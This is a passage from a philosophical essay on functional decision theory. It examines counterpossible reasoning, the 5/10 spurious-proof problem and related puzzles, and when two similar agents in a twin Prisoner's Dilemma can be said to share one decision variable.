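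Supposing instead that Ann had been a different kind of agent causes a problem when there are two agents. A predictor changes her prediction because she has examined Ann, but Bob has not examined anyone. Whether he would have been different too is now an ordinary question about history. If the same teacher taught them both to reason, perhaps a change in the teacher would have changed both. If they arrived at their ways of reasoning independently, like the human and alien calculators at opposite ends of the universe, then Bob would have been just as he is. Ann would then have no reason to cooperate, even if Bob were her exact twin. FDT was supposed to cover agents with no shared history, so its proponents can't simply replace the impossible supposition with this one.

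### Impossible worlds

Many philosophers reject the view that all counterpossibles are true. A common alternative, which goes back to Daniel Nolan in 1997, adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and ranks them all by similarity to the actual world. A counterpossible is true if its conclusion holds in the most similar worlds where its if-clause holds. Nolan proposed that every possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible one, which is called the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition.

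Kocurek notes that the agents who still need counterpossibles violate this condition. Read descriptively, "My decision algorithm returns 'defect'" is true in some possible worlds where Ann uses another function. By Nolan's principle, these worlds are closer than any impossible world in which her actual function returns "defect", but FDT as formulated has her consider one of those impossible worlds instead.

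Huang and Wen think that earlier systems discard too much logic. They argue that gold would still be a metal if it had an atomic number of 50. This is a counterpossible, because gold necessarily has an atomic number of 79, but people still reason about it in the usual way. Huang and Wen therefore divide worlds into *logic-normal* ones, where classical logic holds even if some metaphysical necessity fails, and *anti-logical* ones, where it may not. In an anti-logical world, a statement can be true while "this statement or that one" is false, because the truth of a complex sentence need not depend on the truth of its parts. A stronger version of the system also requires every supposition to pick out at least one world, so that no counterpossible is true merely because there are no worlds to test it in.

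It is unclear where a false sum belongs in this scheme. "6288 + 1048 = 7337" conflicts with the axioms of arithmetic, but it does not have the form "X and not X". It could belong to a logic-normal world where some axiom of arithmetic fails, but then one must say which axiom. In an anti-logical world, it can be true alongside either answer to 6288 + 1049.

The rules leave the same freedom when there are two agents. In Huang and Wen's system, a selection function picks the worlds to consult for each supposition. If Ann's function cannot return "defect" and we suppose that it does, the rules require it to return "defect" in every selected world, but they do not constrain Bob's choice. One model that obeys all the rules selects a world where Bob also defects, and another selects a world where he cooperates. A logic can leave this open because it is meant to cover only the inferences that are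 valid whatever the facts, but Ann needs a particular selection, or a similarity ranking that supplies one.

Kocurek doubts that any one ranking would suit every case and suggests developing different rankings for different applications. Artificial agents might use machine learning to find the ranking that gets them the most utility in typical situations. To train Ann this way, the designer would first have to decide how the Bobs in the training respond when Ann changes her ranking, which is a large part of what Ann wanted to find out. Kocurek also lists accounts that extend causal graphs to mathematical facts. These are closest to FDT's own method, but they require the graph that nobody knows how to construct.

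### The agent that takes $5 instead of $10

Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere have also tried to derive counterfactuals from formal proofs. Suppose a program has access to its own source code, can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and is designed to get as much money as possible. It evaluates each choice by searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this bill, I get this much". *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains how such a program, though it looks reasonable, can end up taking the $5.

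Let S be the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". A simple version of the program searches for a proof of S, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. S looks obviously false, but the program can prove it if it can search through long enough proofs:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The program will find it and take the $5.
2. The program will then get $5, so the first half of S is true.
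3. It will not take the $10. In classical logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The program can prove this much by going through the first three steps using its own source code.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. In symbols, if ⊢ □S → S then ⊢ S, where □S means that S has a proof in the system.
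6. So S has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.

This is called a *spurious proof*. A forum discussion titled *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* distinguishes it from explosion and places the problem in the first step, where a proof of S makes S true because the program acts on it. *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* describes the result as a self-fulfilling certainty. S is true, but only because its if-clause is false, since the program doesn't take the $10. The program's mistake is to treat S as a guide to what would happen if it did. If it had first looked for a similar statement in favour of the $10, the same argument would have led it to take the $10.

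The argument also works in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Ann and her exact twin are programs that defect if they can prove "if I defect, I get $1,000, and if I cooperate, I get $0". If this statement has a proof, both defect and each gets $1,000, so the first half is true. The second half is also true, because neither cooperates and a conditional with a false condition counts as true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and the twins defect. Even identical source code does not guarantee cooperation if the agents use the wrong kind of conditional. If Ann instead plays against Bob, who isn't identical to her, she can prove "if I cooperate, Bob cooperates" whenever she can prove that she will not cooperate, whether or not his program is related to hers.

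One remedy, the *chicken rule*, is to have the program do whatever it proves it will not do. If it proves that it will not take the $10, it takes the $10 at once. To repeat the first step of the spurious proof, the program would now have to show that the chicken rule will not be triggered, which requires proving that some statement has no proof. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, so proving that one has no proof would amount to proving the system consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

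The rule has its own problem in a case known as the troll bridge. A troll will blow up a bridge if an inconsistency in the agent's proof system leads her to cross it. Suppose she can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. If she crosses anyway, her system must be inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge. She has now shown that if "crossing leads to an explosion" has a proof, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof, so she doesn't cross, even though she could have done so safely.

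### Searching from the best outcome down

*Modal updateless decision theory* is a more careful way to choose by proof. Updateless decision theory is a relative of FDT in which an agent chooses a whole policy, a plan for what to do in response to each thing she might observe. The modal version uses the logic of provability, in which a statement counts as possible if the system cannot refute it. Only one act will occur, but if the agent's system cannot refute either act, both count as possible and she can compare them. For each outcome, from best to worst, she looks for a proof that one of her acts leads to it, and she performs the first act for which she finds one. If she finds no such proof, she performs a default act.

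With the two bills, she first looks for a way to get $10. The rules of the game imply that taking the $10 bill gives her $10, so she proves this and takes the bill, without ever looking for reasons to accept $5.

Against an exact twin, Ann first looks for a proof that defecting pays her $1,001,000. Because the twins always choose alike, such a proof would also prove that she won't defect, yet finding it would make her defect. A system that proves only truths therefore has no such proof. She moves on to $1,000,000, proves that cooperating pays that amount because her twin will cooperate too, and cooperates. If Bob instead cooperates whatever she does, she can prove that defecting pays her $1,001,000, and she defects.

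The theory also covers some agents who are not identical. The search uses only the order of the outcomes, so Bob can value money somewhat more than Ann does and still run a search that mirrors hers. Because their positions in the game are symmetrical, a uniqueness theorem in provability logic lets each of them prove that both searches end in the same act, and they cooperate. The proof requires the searches to match in every other respect, including the proof system and the default act. If Bob ranks the outcomes differently or uses stronger axioms, the symmetry argument no longer applies, and whether Ann can prove anything useful about him depends on the details of both programs.

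These definite answers come from a setting without probabilities. Ann either has a proof that her act leads to an outcome or has none, so she cannot represent a Bob who matches her choice 90% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein considered how updateless agents could maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs. Such an agent would evaluate each policy conditional on the logical statement that her algorithm chooses it. When the algorithm chooses something else, that statement is false, and she again has to decide what else would change if it were true.

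### Forgetting instead of supposing

Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes that agents should never suppose anything impossible. An agent who knows everything about herself and her surroundings can see that only one choice is consistent with the facts, so she has no decision to make. She should forget some of what she knows until more than one choice is consistent with what she still knows, and then pick the best of those choices.

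This approach can handle the choice between the two bills. The agent forgets everything about herself except that she takes the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 otherwise. Every value of *p* describes a possible agent, and the best has *p* = 0. Leong also applies the method to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent can see the million. She forgets what she sees as well as what she will do. In the two consistent cases that remain, an agent who takes one box finds the million and an agent who takes both finds only $1,000, so taking one box is better.

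Leong would replace Ann's function *f* with another function *f*′ that returns "defect" on her inputs. Ann then puts *f*′ in place of *f* in every process that depends on *f*. This is consistent, but many functions return "defect" on those inputs, so she still has to choose between them. Leong requires *f*′ to resemble *f* in ways he calls "as of yet unstated". A replacement for addition that makes 6288 + 1048 equal 7337 could add one to every sum, or it could differ from addition only for this pair of numbers.

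If Bob computes a slightly different function *g*, Ann must decide whether to replace *g* too, and with what. Leong holds that such links depend partly on what each agent knows. In his example, two people must each choose A or B, and a predictor knows that each will choose A if told that the other will choose A, or if told that the other will make the same choice. Ann treats Bob's choice as fixed if she is told that he will choose A, but as dependent on hers if she is told that he will choose whatever she chooses. The predictor could tell one thing to Ann and the other to Bob, so that only one of them sees a link. On this view, it may be a mistake to look for a single correct arrow between their variables. But in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma neither person is told anything, so Ann still needs to know which facts about Bob to forget.

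### Using contradictions to rule worlds out

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* proposes using explosion to work out what FDT recommends. If FDT in fact recommends taking one box, then anyone who supposes that it recommends two can prove anything, including 0 = 1. The essay calls such a world contaminated. Supposing that FDT recommends one box doesn't allow a proof of 0 = 1, so that world is clean. An agent would find FDT's actual recommendation by ruling out the contaminated worlds.

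The author thinks the idea probably won't work and gives several reasons. FDT has no axiomatic system for carrying out the proofs. The agent would have to keep the mathematics inside her model strictly separate from the mathematics she uses to examine it. And failing to find a proof that a world is consistent would not show that the world is contaminated.

This test is also circular. FDT is supposed to reach its recommendation by comparing what would happen under each output, but the test presupposes that the recommendation already exists. If the function were defined as returning whichever output leaves the world clean, either "cooperate" or "defect" would satisfy the definition, because whichever one it returned would be the one that left the world clean.

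With two agents, the test never gives Ann both *r*<sub>C</sub> and *r*<sub>D</sub>, so she can't make the comparison she wanted. In the clean world, she and Bob both do what they actually do. If she cooperates there, she can see whether he does too, but she has discarded the only world in which she could see what he would have done had she defected.

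## When do two agents share one decision variable?

In FDT, Bob's choice changes with Ann's if they both compute what Yudkowsky and Soares call "the same function", but people use that phrase in several ways. The differences do not matter if Ann and Bob are exact copies in exactly the same situation. If they are only similar, whether Bob's choice changes with Ann's depends on which meaning is used.

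### Same text, same algorithm, same outputs

Suppose Ann's decision function is a short program. It reads two payoffs, one for mutual cooperation and one for mutual defection, and cooperates if mutual cooperation pays more. Bob might run any of three other programs:

- a translation of Ann's program into another programming language;
- a list that someone made by running Ann's program on every pair of payoffs up to some limit and writing down the answers;
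- a "ten-times rule", which cooperates only if mutual cooperation pays at least ten times as much as mutual defection.

All four programs agree on the payoffs that Ann and Bob actually face, but they do not agree everywhere:

| Mutual cooperation / mutual defection | Ann's program | Translation | List | Ten-times rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 / $1,000 (the present problem) | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
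| $50 / $1 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| $3 / $1 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect |

Whether Bob's program counts as the same as Ann's depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Translation | List | Ten-times rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same program text | no | no | no |
| Same algorithm | yes | no | no |
| Same output on every input | yes | yes | no |
| Same output on the present input | yes | yes | yes |

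Suppose Bob uses the ten-times rule, and Ann asks what would happen if her program returned "defect" on the present payoffs. If one matching output is enough for them to share a variable, Bob would defect too and she would get $1,000. Under the other three criteria, he would still cooperate and she would get $1,001,000. Cooperating pays her $1,000,000 in either case, so her decision depends on which criterion she uses.

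Two agents can share one decision variable even if their programs have different texts. Renaming a variable in Ann's program changes the text without changing what it computes, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow their two calculators to differ in design. The agents can also use different algorithms. One calculator might add column by column while another counts up from 6288 in steps of one, but both compute 6288 + 1048, so Ann should expect them to agree. Sharing an algorithm is also not enough, since a calculator uses the same algorithm for 6288 + 1048 and 6288 + 1049.

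Mathematicians usually treat two functions as the same if they give the same output for every input, no matter how they compute it. This definition fits FDT's talk of functions and admits the list, but it makes the comparison depend on unrelated problems. If Ann and Bob agree about every Prisoner's Dilemma but would make different moves in one chess position, they compute different functions. The forum post *Notes on can you control the past* points out that cooperation requires less than this. A copy of Ann's entire mind would make the same drawings as she does, but she only needs a second instance of her decision algorithm, which is "notably smaller than your entire mind".

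It is hard to say how much of Ann's function is relevant. If the relevant part covers every Prisoner's Dilemma, the ten-times rule is a different function, because it defects when the payoffs are $3 and $1. If the relevant part covers only dilemmas with very lopsided payoffs, the ten-times rule is the same function as hers.

Requiring two agents' outputs to match only for the present payoffs is too weak a criterion, because a single matching output satisfies it. Both 6288 + 1048 and 2 × 3668 equal 7336, but someone who imagines that the sum is 7337 has no reason to change the product. Similarly, if Ann cooperates and Bob cooperates whatever the payoffs, their outputs match, but Ann would be wrong to think that he would defect if she did. She also couldn't apply this criterion while deciding, because she doesn't yet know her own output.

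### The strict reading

FDT's formula names each decision variable by the agent's prior, dependence graph and observations, so on a strict reading, two agents share a variable only if all three match.

Yudkowsky and Soares follow this reading in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Their graph has one variable for what the agent does on seeing a full box and another for what she does on seeing an empty one. When she sees a full box, she sets only the first variable, which doesn't change the probability *q* that she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 + $10*q* and taking both is worth $10,010 + $990*q*, so she takes one box whatever *q* is. She has the same beliefs and desires in both cases, so a difference in what she sees is enough to give her two variables. Yudkowsky and Soares also use separate variables in the smoking lesion problem,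 for versions of an agent that differ only in whether they like smoking.

Taken literally, the strict reading could separate even twins. If Ann's room is red and Bob's is blue, they have different observations. A reader's comment on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, an essay critical of FDT, explains how an agent in Ann's position could still prove that the two choices match:

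1. Ann supposes that FDT returns "cooperate" for her, and considers a complete record of that computation.
2. She swaps "red" and "blue" throughout. Colours play no part in the reasoning, so the result is still a valid record. It now shows FDT returning "cooperate" for someone in a blue room whose twin is in a red one.
3. Bob's program is in a language that differs from hers only in that capital and small letters have exchanged meanings. Translating a program does not change what it does, so Bob's program cooperates too.
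4. The same steps show that if FDT returns "defect" for her, Bob defects.

Ann can therefore relax the strict reading to allow for differences in labelling. For example, the names in the two agents' models can differ, since each agent can write "my act" and "the other's act" instead of "Ann's" and "Bob's". But she can't ignore differences in the numbers used in the reasoning. If she swaps 0.9 and 0.8 throughout the record, correct calculations become wrong, and the record no longer describes anything FDT would do. So if Bob's beliefs or tastes differ even slightly from Ann's, he still has his own decision variable.

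### The broad reading

The informal argument for cooperating with a twin relies only on the reasoning the twins share, which suggests a looser criterion. On a broad reading, agents who reason alike share a decision variable even if their beliefs or circumstances differ somewhat.

Some results that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for FDT seem to need the broad reading. For instance, they say that FDT agents form successful voting coalitions. But no two voters have exactly the same beliefs and observations, so on the strict reading each would set a variable that controls only one vote.

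*Cheating Death in Damascus* does not settle which reading it uses. It says that all instances of a function vary together in the situations an FDT agent imagines, but it explains the link between twins by saying that both implement the same algorithm. The two explanations agree for identical twins, who share both a function and an algorithm, but they disagree for Ann and Bob, because Bob's list computes the same function as Ann's program by a different algorithm.

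Reasoning alike is also not just a weaker form of the criteria in the table. The broad reading would seem to exclude Bob's list, which gives the same answers as Ann's program, because looking up an answer is very different from comparing payoffs. It would also seem to include the ten-times rule, which sometimes gives a different answer from Ann's program but is based on the same considerations.

It also needs some measure of how much similarity is enough. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* asks whether a change in one's own algorithm would change the algorithm of one's brother, of a nearly exact copy, or of the next version of the same AI model. It argues that no fact could settle this, and that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor's algorithm is presumably not exactly the agent's. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the predictor has an accurate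 model of the agent, but this reply doesn't extend to Ann and Bob, because Bob has no model of Ann.

### Is there a fact about which algorithm something runs?

All of these criteria assume that a physical object definitely runs one program and not another. The philosopher William MacAskill denies this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a calculator from a foreign land that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator doesn't. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4.

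If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in that country write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact makes either description correct. A predictor who simulates Ann would then run her algorithm on one interpretation but not on another, and it would be indeterminate whether FDT recommends one box or two. He believes the problem would remain even if FDT required only similar algorithms.

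Theories of computation may make the problem worse. MacAskill says that most of them count a process as running an algorithm if some mapping pairs the process's states with the algorithm's, and one process can fit many mappings. If part of the US economy happened to match Ann's function in this way, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output.

The calculator example itself may not be much of a problem for FDT. Whatever we call the algorithms, the foreign calculator must compute 2 + 2 before it can show −4, so both displays depend on the sum. We could equally describe the ordinary calculator as computing −4 and dropping the sign, and the displays would still change together.

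The comment about the coloured rooms offers a similar test. The calculators count as running the same algorithm because knowing what one shows helps you work out what the other shows. The commenter admits that the test works only for programs that are hard enough to run that a shortcut would be noticeable. But an agent's own program is like this for her while she is still deciding.

This test may also exclude the economy. Someone would ordinarily have to know both the economy's states and the steps of Ann's reasoning before pairing them, so learning Ann's output would tell them nothing new about the economy. If some part of the economy did go through the same steps, in a way that let Ann predict it, a proponent of FDT could accept that this part depends on her function.

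The test is less helpful with Bob because both a proof that his output equals Ann's and much weaker evidence, such as the news that they had the same teacher, would pass it. The commenter explicitly relies on proof rather than statistical correlation. The proof about coloured rooms fails once the two agents differ in something that affects their calculations.

Abram Demski, a researcher who had given feedback on a draft of MacAskill's critique, replied in the comments that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for several theories, so its vagueness was partly deliberate. He also thinks the indeterminacy affects FDT's rivals. Evidential decision theory, for example, has serious problems when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions.

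Other parts of philosophy also need facts about computation. Anyone who holds that an animal's suffering depends on the computations in its brain assumes that the brain performs some computations and not others, and needs an account of computation that does not imply the economy performs the same ones by accident. But that account might be too coarse for Ann's case. It could show that Bob's brain compares payoffs and a stone does not, without showing whether the ten-times rule is Ann's function.

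MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line between common causes and predictors where none exists. He imagines a physical process that both inclines people to take one box and determines whether the million is there. This process is a common cause, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. He then supposes that the process changes little by little until it is a predictor that models the agent. At some point FDT's advice must switch to taking one box, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small change could matter.

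A switch is not a fault in itself, because any theory that maximises expected utility changes its advice at some point as the probabilities change. In Ann's case, the switch comes when *r*<sub>C</sub> − *r*<sub>D</sub> passes 0.001. The objection would be much weaker if these probabilities changed gradually as the process did. But two agents either share a variable, in which case the difference is 1, or they do not, in which case the criterion of sameness provides no value for the difference.

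### Correlations that survive a change of source code

MacAskill points out that a predictor need not run anything like Ann's algorithm. The predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or how Ann has chosen in the past. One way to sort such cases without comparing algorithms is to imagine giving Ann different source code. On this proposal, a prediction depends on Ann to the extent that it would still match her choices whichever code she ran.

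A prediction based on nationality fails this test, because a Scot with different code might choose differently but would get the same prediction. A prediction based on Ann's earlier games passes if she ran the same code then, because different code would have left a different record.

This probably adds nothing to the original definition. Suppose the predictor looks at Ann's last hundred games and fills the closed box if she took one box in more than half of them. Those earlier choices were also outputs of Ann's decision function, so they already depend on it in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, and they caused the prediction. If Ann sets her function's output to "one box", she imagines that she also took one box in all the earlier games, and therefore that the closed box is full.

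However, this defence of the original definition relies on the broad reading. On the strict reading, each game has its own variable, because Ann had played fewer games on each earlier occasion and so had different observations.

The proposal also mentions only predictors, and Bob does not predict Ann. If we apply it to him anyway, it surprisingly implies that Bob's choice does not depend on Ann's, even if he is her exact twin. This is because someone who rewrites Ann's code and leaves Bob's alone can make Ann defect while Bob continues to cooperate, which breaks the correlation. We could avoid this result by insisting that changing Ann's code means changing every copy of it, but then we would have to say which programs are copies.

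### How far does the supposition reach?

The broad reading also raises the opposite worry, that too much will change along with Ann's choice. Schwarz says that if FDT recommended taking two boxes, every FDT agent in history would take two.

Schwarz illustrates the consequences with a case called Procreation, in which a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, there is a significant probability that the man would not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells the man to have children.

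Suppose never existing is worth 0, a miserable life with children is worth 10 and a good life without them is worth 50. Let *q* be the probability that the father would have had no children if FDT had recommended having none. Having children is worth 10 to the son and not having them is worth 50(1 − *q*), so he has children if *q* exceeds 0.8. On the strict reading, the father has a separate variable because his beliefs and observations differ from his son's. Setting the son's variable then does not change the father's choice, so *q* is 0 and the son has no children.

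One objection to Procreation is that father and son can't face the same problem. A reader of Schwarz's blog argued in October 2022 that the son has a reason to have children, because his own existence depends on the choice, but that the case provides no such reason for the father. A father who followed FDT would therefore have had no children. The two decisions must differ, and the reader held that any difference would remove the link between them.

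Schwarz replied that the son only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. He added that causal and evidential decision theory can handle the case without paradox, and asked for a proper application of FDT instead of "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement". An earlier comment had extended the objection by arguing that if the father's existence also depended on *his* father's choice, and so on, the problem has to begin with some ancestor who had no such reason to have children.

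The objection is good, but it creates a problem for FDT's proponents. If a difference in the reasons available to father and son breaks the dependence between their choices, then a difference in the reasons available to Ann and Bob should do the same.

Others complain that Procreation is unfair. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, argues that it punishes agents for following FDT rather than for the decisions FDT makes, because the case specifies that the father followed FDT. Another reader of Schwarz's blog argued similarly in January 2022 that a causal decision theorist who stays childless has a good life, while an FDT agent who does so would never have existed. Both complaints assume that the son's supposition extends to his father's choice, which is true only on the broad reading.

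In a comment on Schwarz's post, a reader gives the further example of three identical autopilots. A circuit follows the majority of their commands, in case a cosmic ray corrupts one of them. If two autopilots agree, the third has no effect on the plane. An autopilot that followed FDT would suppose that all three gave the same command, which seems the right way to fly the plane. But the autopilots issue commands many times a second in almost identical circumstances. The reader worries that the supposition would change their earlier commands too, contradicting what the instruments show about the flight, and that the plane might then crash. Schwarz sees no reason why it would crash, but he accepts that if FDT advised changing course now, the autopilots would presumably have voted to change course in the past as well.

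The strict reading avoids this problem because each new measurement changes the observation in the variable's name. But if the three autopilots have their own sensors, and the measurements differ in the last decimal place, the strict reading gives each autopilot its own variable. Each would then conclude that its command made no difference.

With people, the supposition could extend much further back in time. Ann might suppose that only she, her exact copies and exact simulations of her defect. She might instead suppose that everyone who follows FDT defects in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Or she might suppose that her way of reasoning has always led to defection. In that case, early humans who reasoned as she does might have defected on one another and died out, and Ann would not exist to collect $1,000. She needs a limit that includes Bob but excludes these early humans. Similarity in reasoning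 does not provide one, because some of them may have reasoned more like her than Bob does.

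## What happens when the two agents want different things?

FDT's formula gives Ann and Bob separate decision variables whenever they want different things, even if they reason in the same way and agree about every fact. This is because the name of each variable contains the agent's prior, which includes the agent's utility function. Yudkowsky and Soares work through one example, the smoking lesion problem, in which one person has two possible utility functions and therefore two decision variables.

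### A smoker with two possible utility functions

The lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them a fatal cancer, though smoking itself does no harm. Yudkowsky and Soares write *U*<sub>S</sub> for the utility function of someone with the lesion, who values smoking at $1,000, and *U*<sub>R</sub> for that of someone without it, who values smoking at −$1. Both value escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. The corresponding priors are *P*<sub>S</sub> and *P*<sub>R</sub>, and each has its own decision variable. Ann can't tell which utility function she has. Her graph has arrows from both variables to her act, and the lesion determines which one controls it.

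Suppose Ann does have the lesion. Let *p* be the probability she gives to having it, and *q* the probability that she would smoke if she did not. She sets the variable for *P*<sub>S</sub>, which leaves *p* and *q* as they were:

$$EU(\text{smoke}) = p(10{,}000 + 1{,}000) + (1-p)(990{,}000 + 1{,}000q)$$

$$EU(\text{refrain}) = p(10{,}000) + (1-p)(990{,}000 + 1{,}000q)$$

The 10,000 is the value of the 1% chance of avoiding cancer if she has the lesion, and the 990,000 is the value of the 99% chance if she doesn't. Everything after the first bracket is the same in both lines, so smoking is better by *p* × $1,000. The correct value of *q* is 0, since someone who dislikes smoking won't smoke, but Ann reaches the right answer even if she is unsure of this. She counts smoking as worth $1,000 even in the case where she would have disliked it, because she evaluates everything with *U*<sub>S</sub>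 without knowing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask what would happen if the two variables were linked. Suppose that whatever Ann sets the first variable to, the second takes the same value. Then *q* is 1 when she supposes that she smokes and 0 when she supposes that she refrains. Smoking is now worth 11,000*p* + 991,000(1 − *p*) and refraining 10,000*p* + 990,000(1 − *p*), so the gap is exactly $1,000. A weaker link gives a gap somewhere between *p* × $1,000 and $1,000. Ann smokes in every case, so nobody checking the verdict would notice whether the graph should have contained a link. (She would refrain only if the second variable tended to take the opposite value from the first. For perfect opposites, this happens when *p* is below one half.)

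In the twin dilemma, the same omission changes which choice is better. Cooperating costs Ann $1,000, while Bob's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to her. If Bob has his own variable and Ann leaves it at a fixed probability, defecting is better by $1,000. If his variable always takes the same value as hers, cooperating is better by $999,000. By contrast, the other possible smoker can add at most $1,000 to the gap, and only in favor of the choice that was already better.

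The lesion problem is therefore a poor test of how FDT should treat agents with different wants. A perfect link between the choices of the two versions of Ann would have been a mistake there, because she smokes if she likes smoking and refrains if she dislikes it. But the rule that separates these two versions would also separate one who values smoking at $1,000 from one who values it at $999, although both would smoke for the same reason.

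### Do selfish twins want the same thing?

It is not obvious that even exact twins have the same utility function. Each of them wants money for herself or himself and is indifferent to the other's. We can describe this as one desire, "money for me", which both twins have, or as two desires, "money for Ann" and "money for Bob". There is also a third possibility, that both twins want money for Ann:

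| What the twins want | Number of utility functions | Do their interests conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Each wants "money for me" | one | yes |
| Ann wants "money for Ann", Bob wants "money for Bob" | two | yes |
| Both want "money for Ann" | one | no |

The last row shows the case where Ann's desires refer to her by name and we copy her mind exactly. Both twins would then be happiest if Ann defected and Bob cooperated, because Ann would get $1,001,000, so they would no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

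Yudkowsky and Soares do not say which description enters *P*. Their twin reasons that she would be "personally better off" if both cooperated, which suggests "money for me". But the utility function in their formula takes only an outcome as input, not the agent evaluating it. If an outcome is a full account of who gets what, the twins have different functions, because Ann's assigns 1,001,000 to the outcome where only Bob cooperates and Bob's assigns it 0. If an outcome is just "I get $1,001,000", both twins can have the same function.

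If the named description is right and we read the formula literally, exact twins have different priors, separate variables and no reason to cooperate, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares conclude. They could avoid this result by allowing the kind of relabelling that dealt with the red and blue rooms. Swapping "Ann" and "Bob" throughout a record of Ann's reasoning turns "money for Ann" into "money for Bob" and leaves every calculation correct, but only because the payoffs are symmetrical.

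How a desire could refer to oneself without a name is a separate puzzle. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, lists three ways to build a selfish agent in a forum post, *Where do selfish values come from?*:

- The agent's utility depends on what it perceives. Two such agents can have the same utility function, since each applies it to its own perceptions.
- The agent's utility depends on the state of the world and includes a detailed, fixed description of the agent. Ann and Bob would then have two functions if the descriptions differed. If one description fitted both of them, each would care about both.
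- The agent starts by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same one. Ann and Bob would share a utility function until Ann saw a red room and Bob a blue one.

A reader of the post compares the word "me" to a file offset, a number that gives the location of some data on a computer's disk. The same number leads to different data on a different computer. Similarly, Ann and Bob could have utility functions with the same text and yet want different things.

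Two agents can share such a text and still have different aims. In another example from the discussion, an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. If the egoist thinks she is equally likely to become either copy, then before the copying the first option is worth half a unit to her and the second is worth one, so she hopes the chooser will pick the second. Once she is the chooser, the first option is worth one unit to her and the second is worth nothing. She would therefore want to change her values before the copying.

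Dai returned to this problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), where he says that updateless decision theory avoids it only by assuming that agents have no values of the "money for me" sort. This assumption is implicit in the kind of utility function the theory accepts. Dai thinks people do seem to have such values, and he leaves open what to do about them. One reader replied that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and that an agent who doesn't is irrational, like someone whose preferences shift as a reward comes closer. That may be right for an egoist who knows she is about to be copied, but Ann and Bob may never have been one person, in which case they never had an occasion to make the commitment.

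### How different can Bob's wants be?

Suppose we settle on "money for me", so that exact twins share a variable, but Bob dislikes cooperating, which lowers his utility by the equivalent of *k* dollars whenever he does it. The rest of the dilemma is unchanged. The calculations below are not from the FDT literature, though *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a forum post, notes that people usually get at least slightly different utilities from the same outcomes.

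If Bob's choice always matches Ann's, he gets 1,000,000 − *k* from cooperating and 1,000 from defecting, so he cooperates as long as *k* is below $999,000. If the choices are not linked at all, he gains 1,000 + *k* by defecting. In between, he cooperates only if setting his variable to "cooperate" instead of "defect" raises the probability that Ann cooperates by more than 0.001 + *k*/1,000,000:

| *k* | Bob's gain from cooperating, perfect link | Bob's gain from defecting, no link | Rise in Ann's probability that Bob needs |
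|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $999,000 | $1,000 | 0.001 |
| $1 | $998,999 | $1,001 | 0.001001 |
| $99,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 | 0.1 |
| $499,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0.5 |
| $899,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 | 0.9 |
| $1,099,000 | −$100,000 | $1,100,000 | 1.1 (impossible) |

Above $999,000, Ann and Bob can't share a variable, because Ann would want to set it to "cooperate" and Bob would want to set it to "defect". Below $999,000, they rank mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the same order, so it makes no difference whose utility function we use to set a shared variable.

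Ann and Bob's agreement about the ranking does not show that their choices are linked, however. Take *k* = $1. If both assume a link, both cooperate, and their choices match as they expected. If both assume no link, both defect, and the outcome is consistent with that assumption too. The same holds for every *k* up to $999,000. Neither could learn from the outcome which assumption was correct, though Ann is $999,000 richer if both assume a link.

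On the strict reading, even a distaste worth one cent to Bob breaks the link. A distaste worth $1 to him then costs each of them nearly a million dollars. On the broad reading, the link survives some differences in taste. But as *k* grows, Bob does the same calculation with a larger number, so similarity of reasoning gives no reason for the link to break at $10 rather than $500,000.

A link that weakened gradually as *k* rose would be more natural, but it would have to be strong enough for both players. Suppose that *k* is $899,000 and that either player's setting raises the other's probability of cooperating by 0.5. Ann calculates that cooperating is better by $499,000, but Bob calculates that defecting is better by $400,000, so he defects. If Ann can work this out, she has no reason to cooperate with him, and her starting figure of 0.5 was wrong. The link easily meets her own requirement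 of 0.001, but that doesn't help her unless it also meets Bob's.

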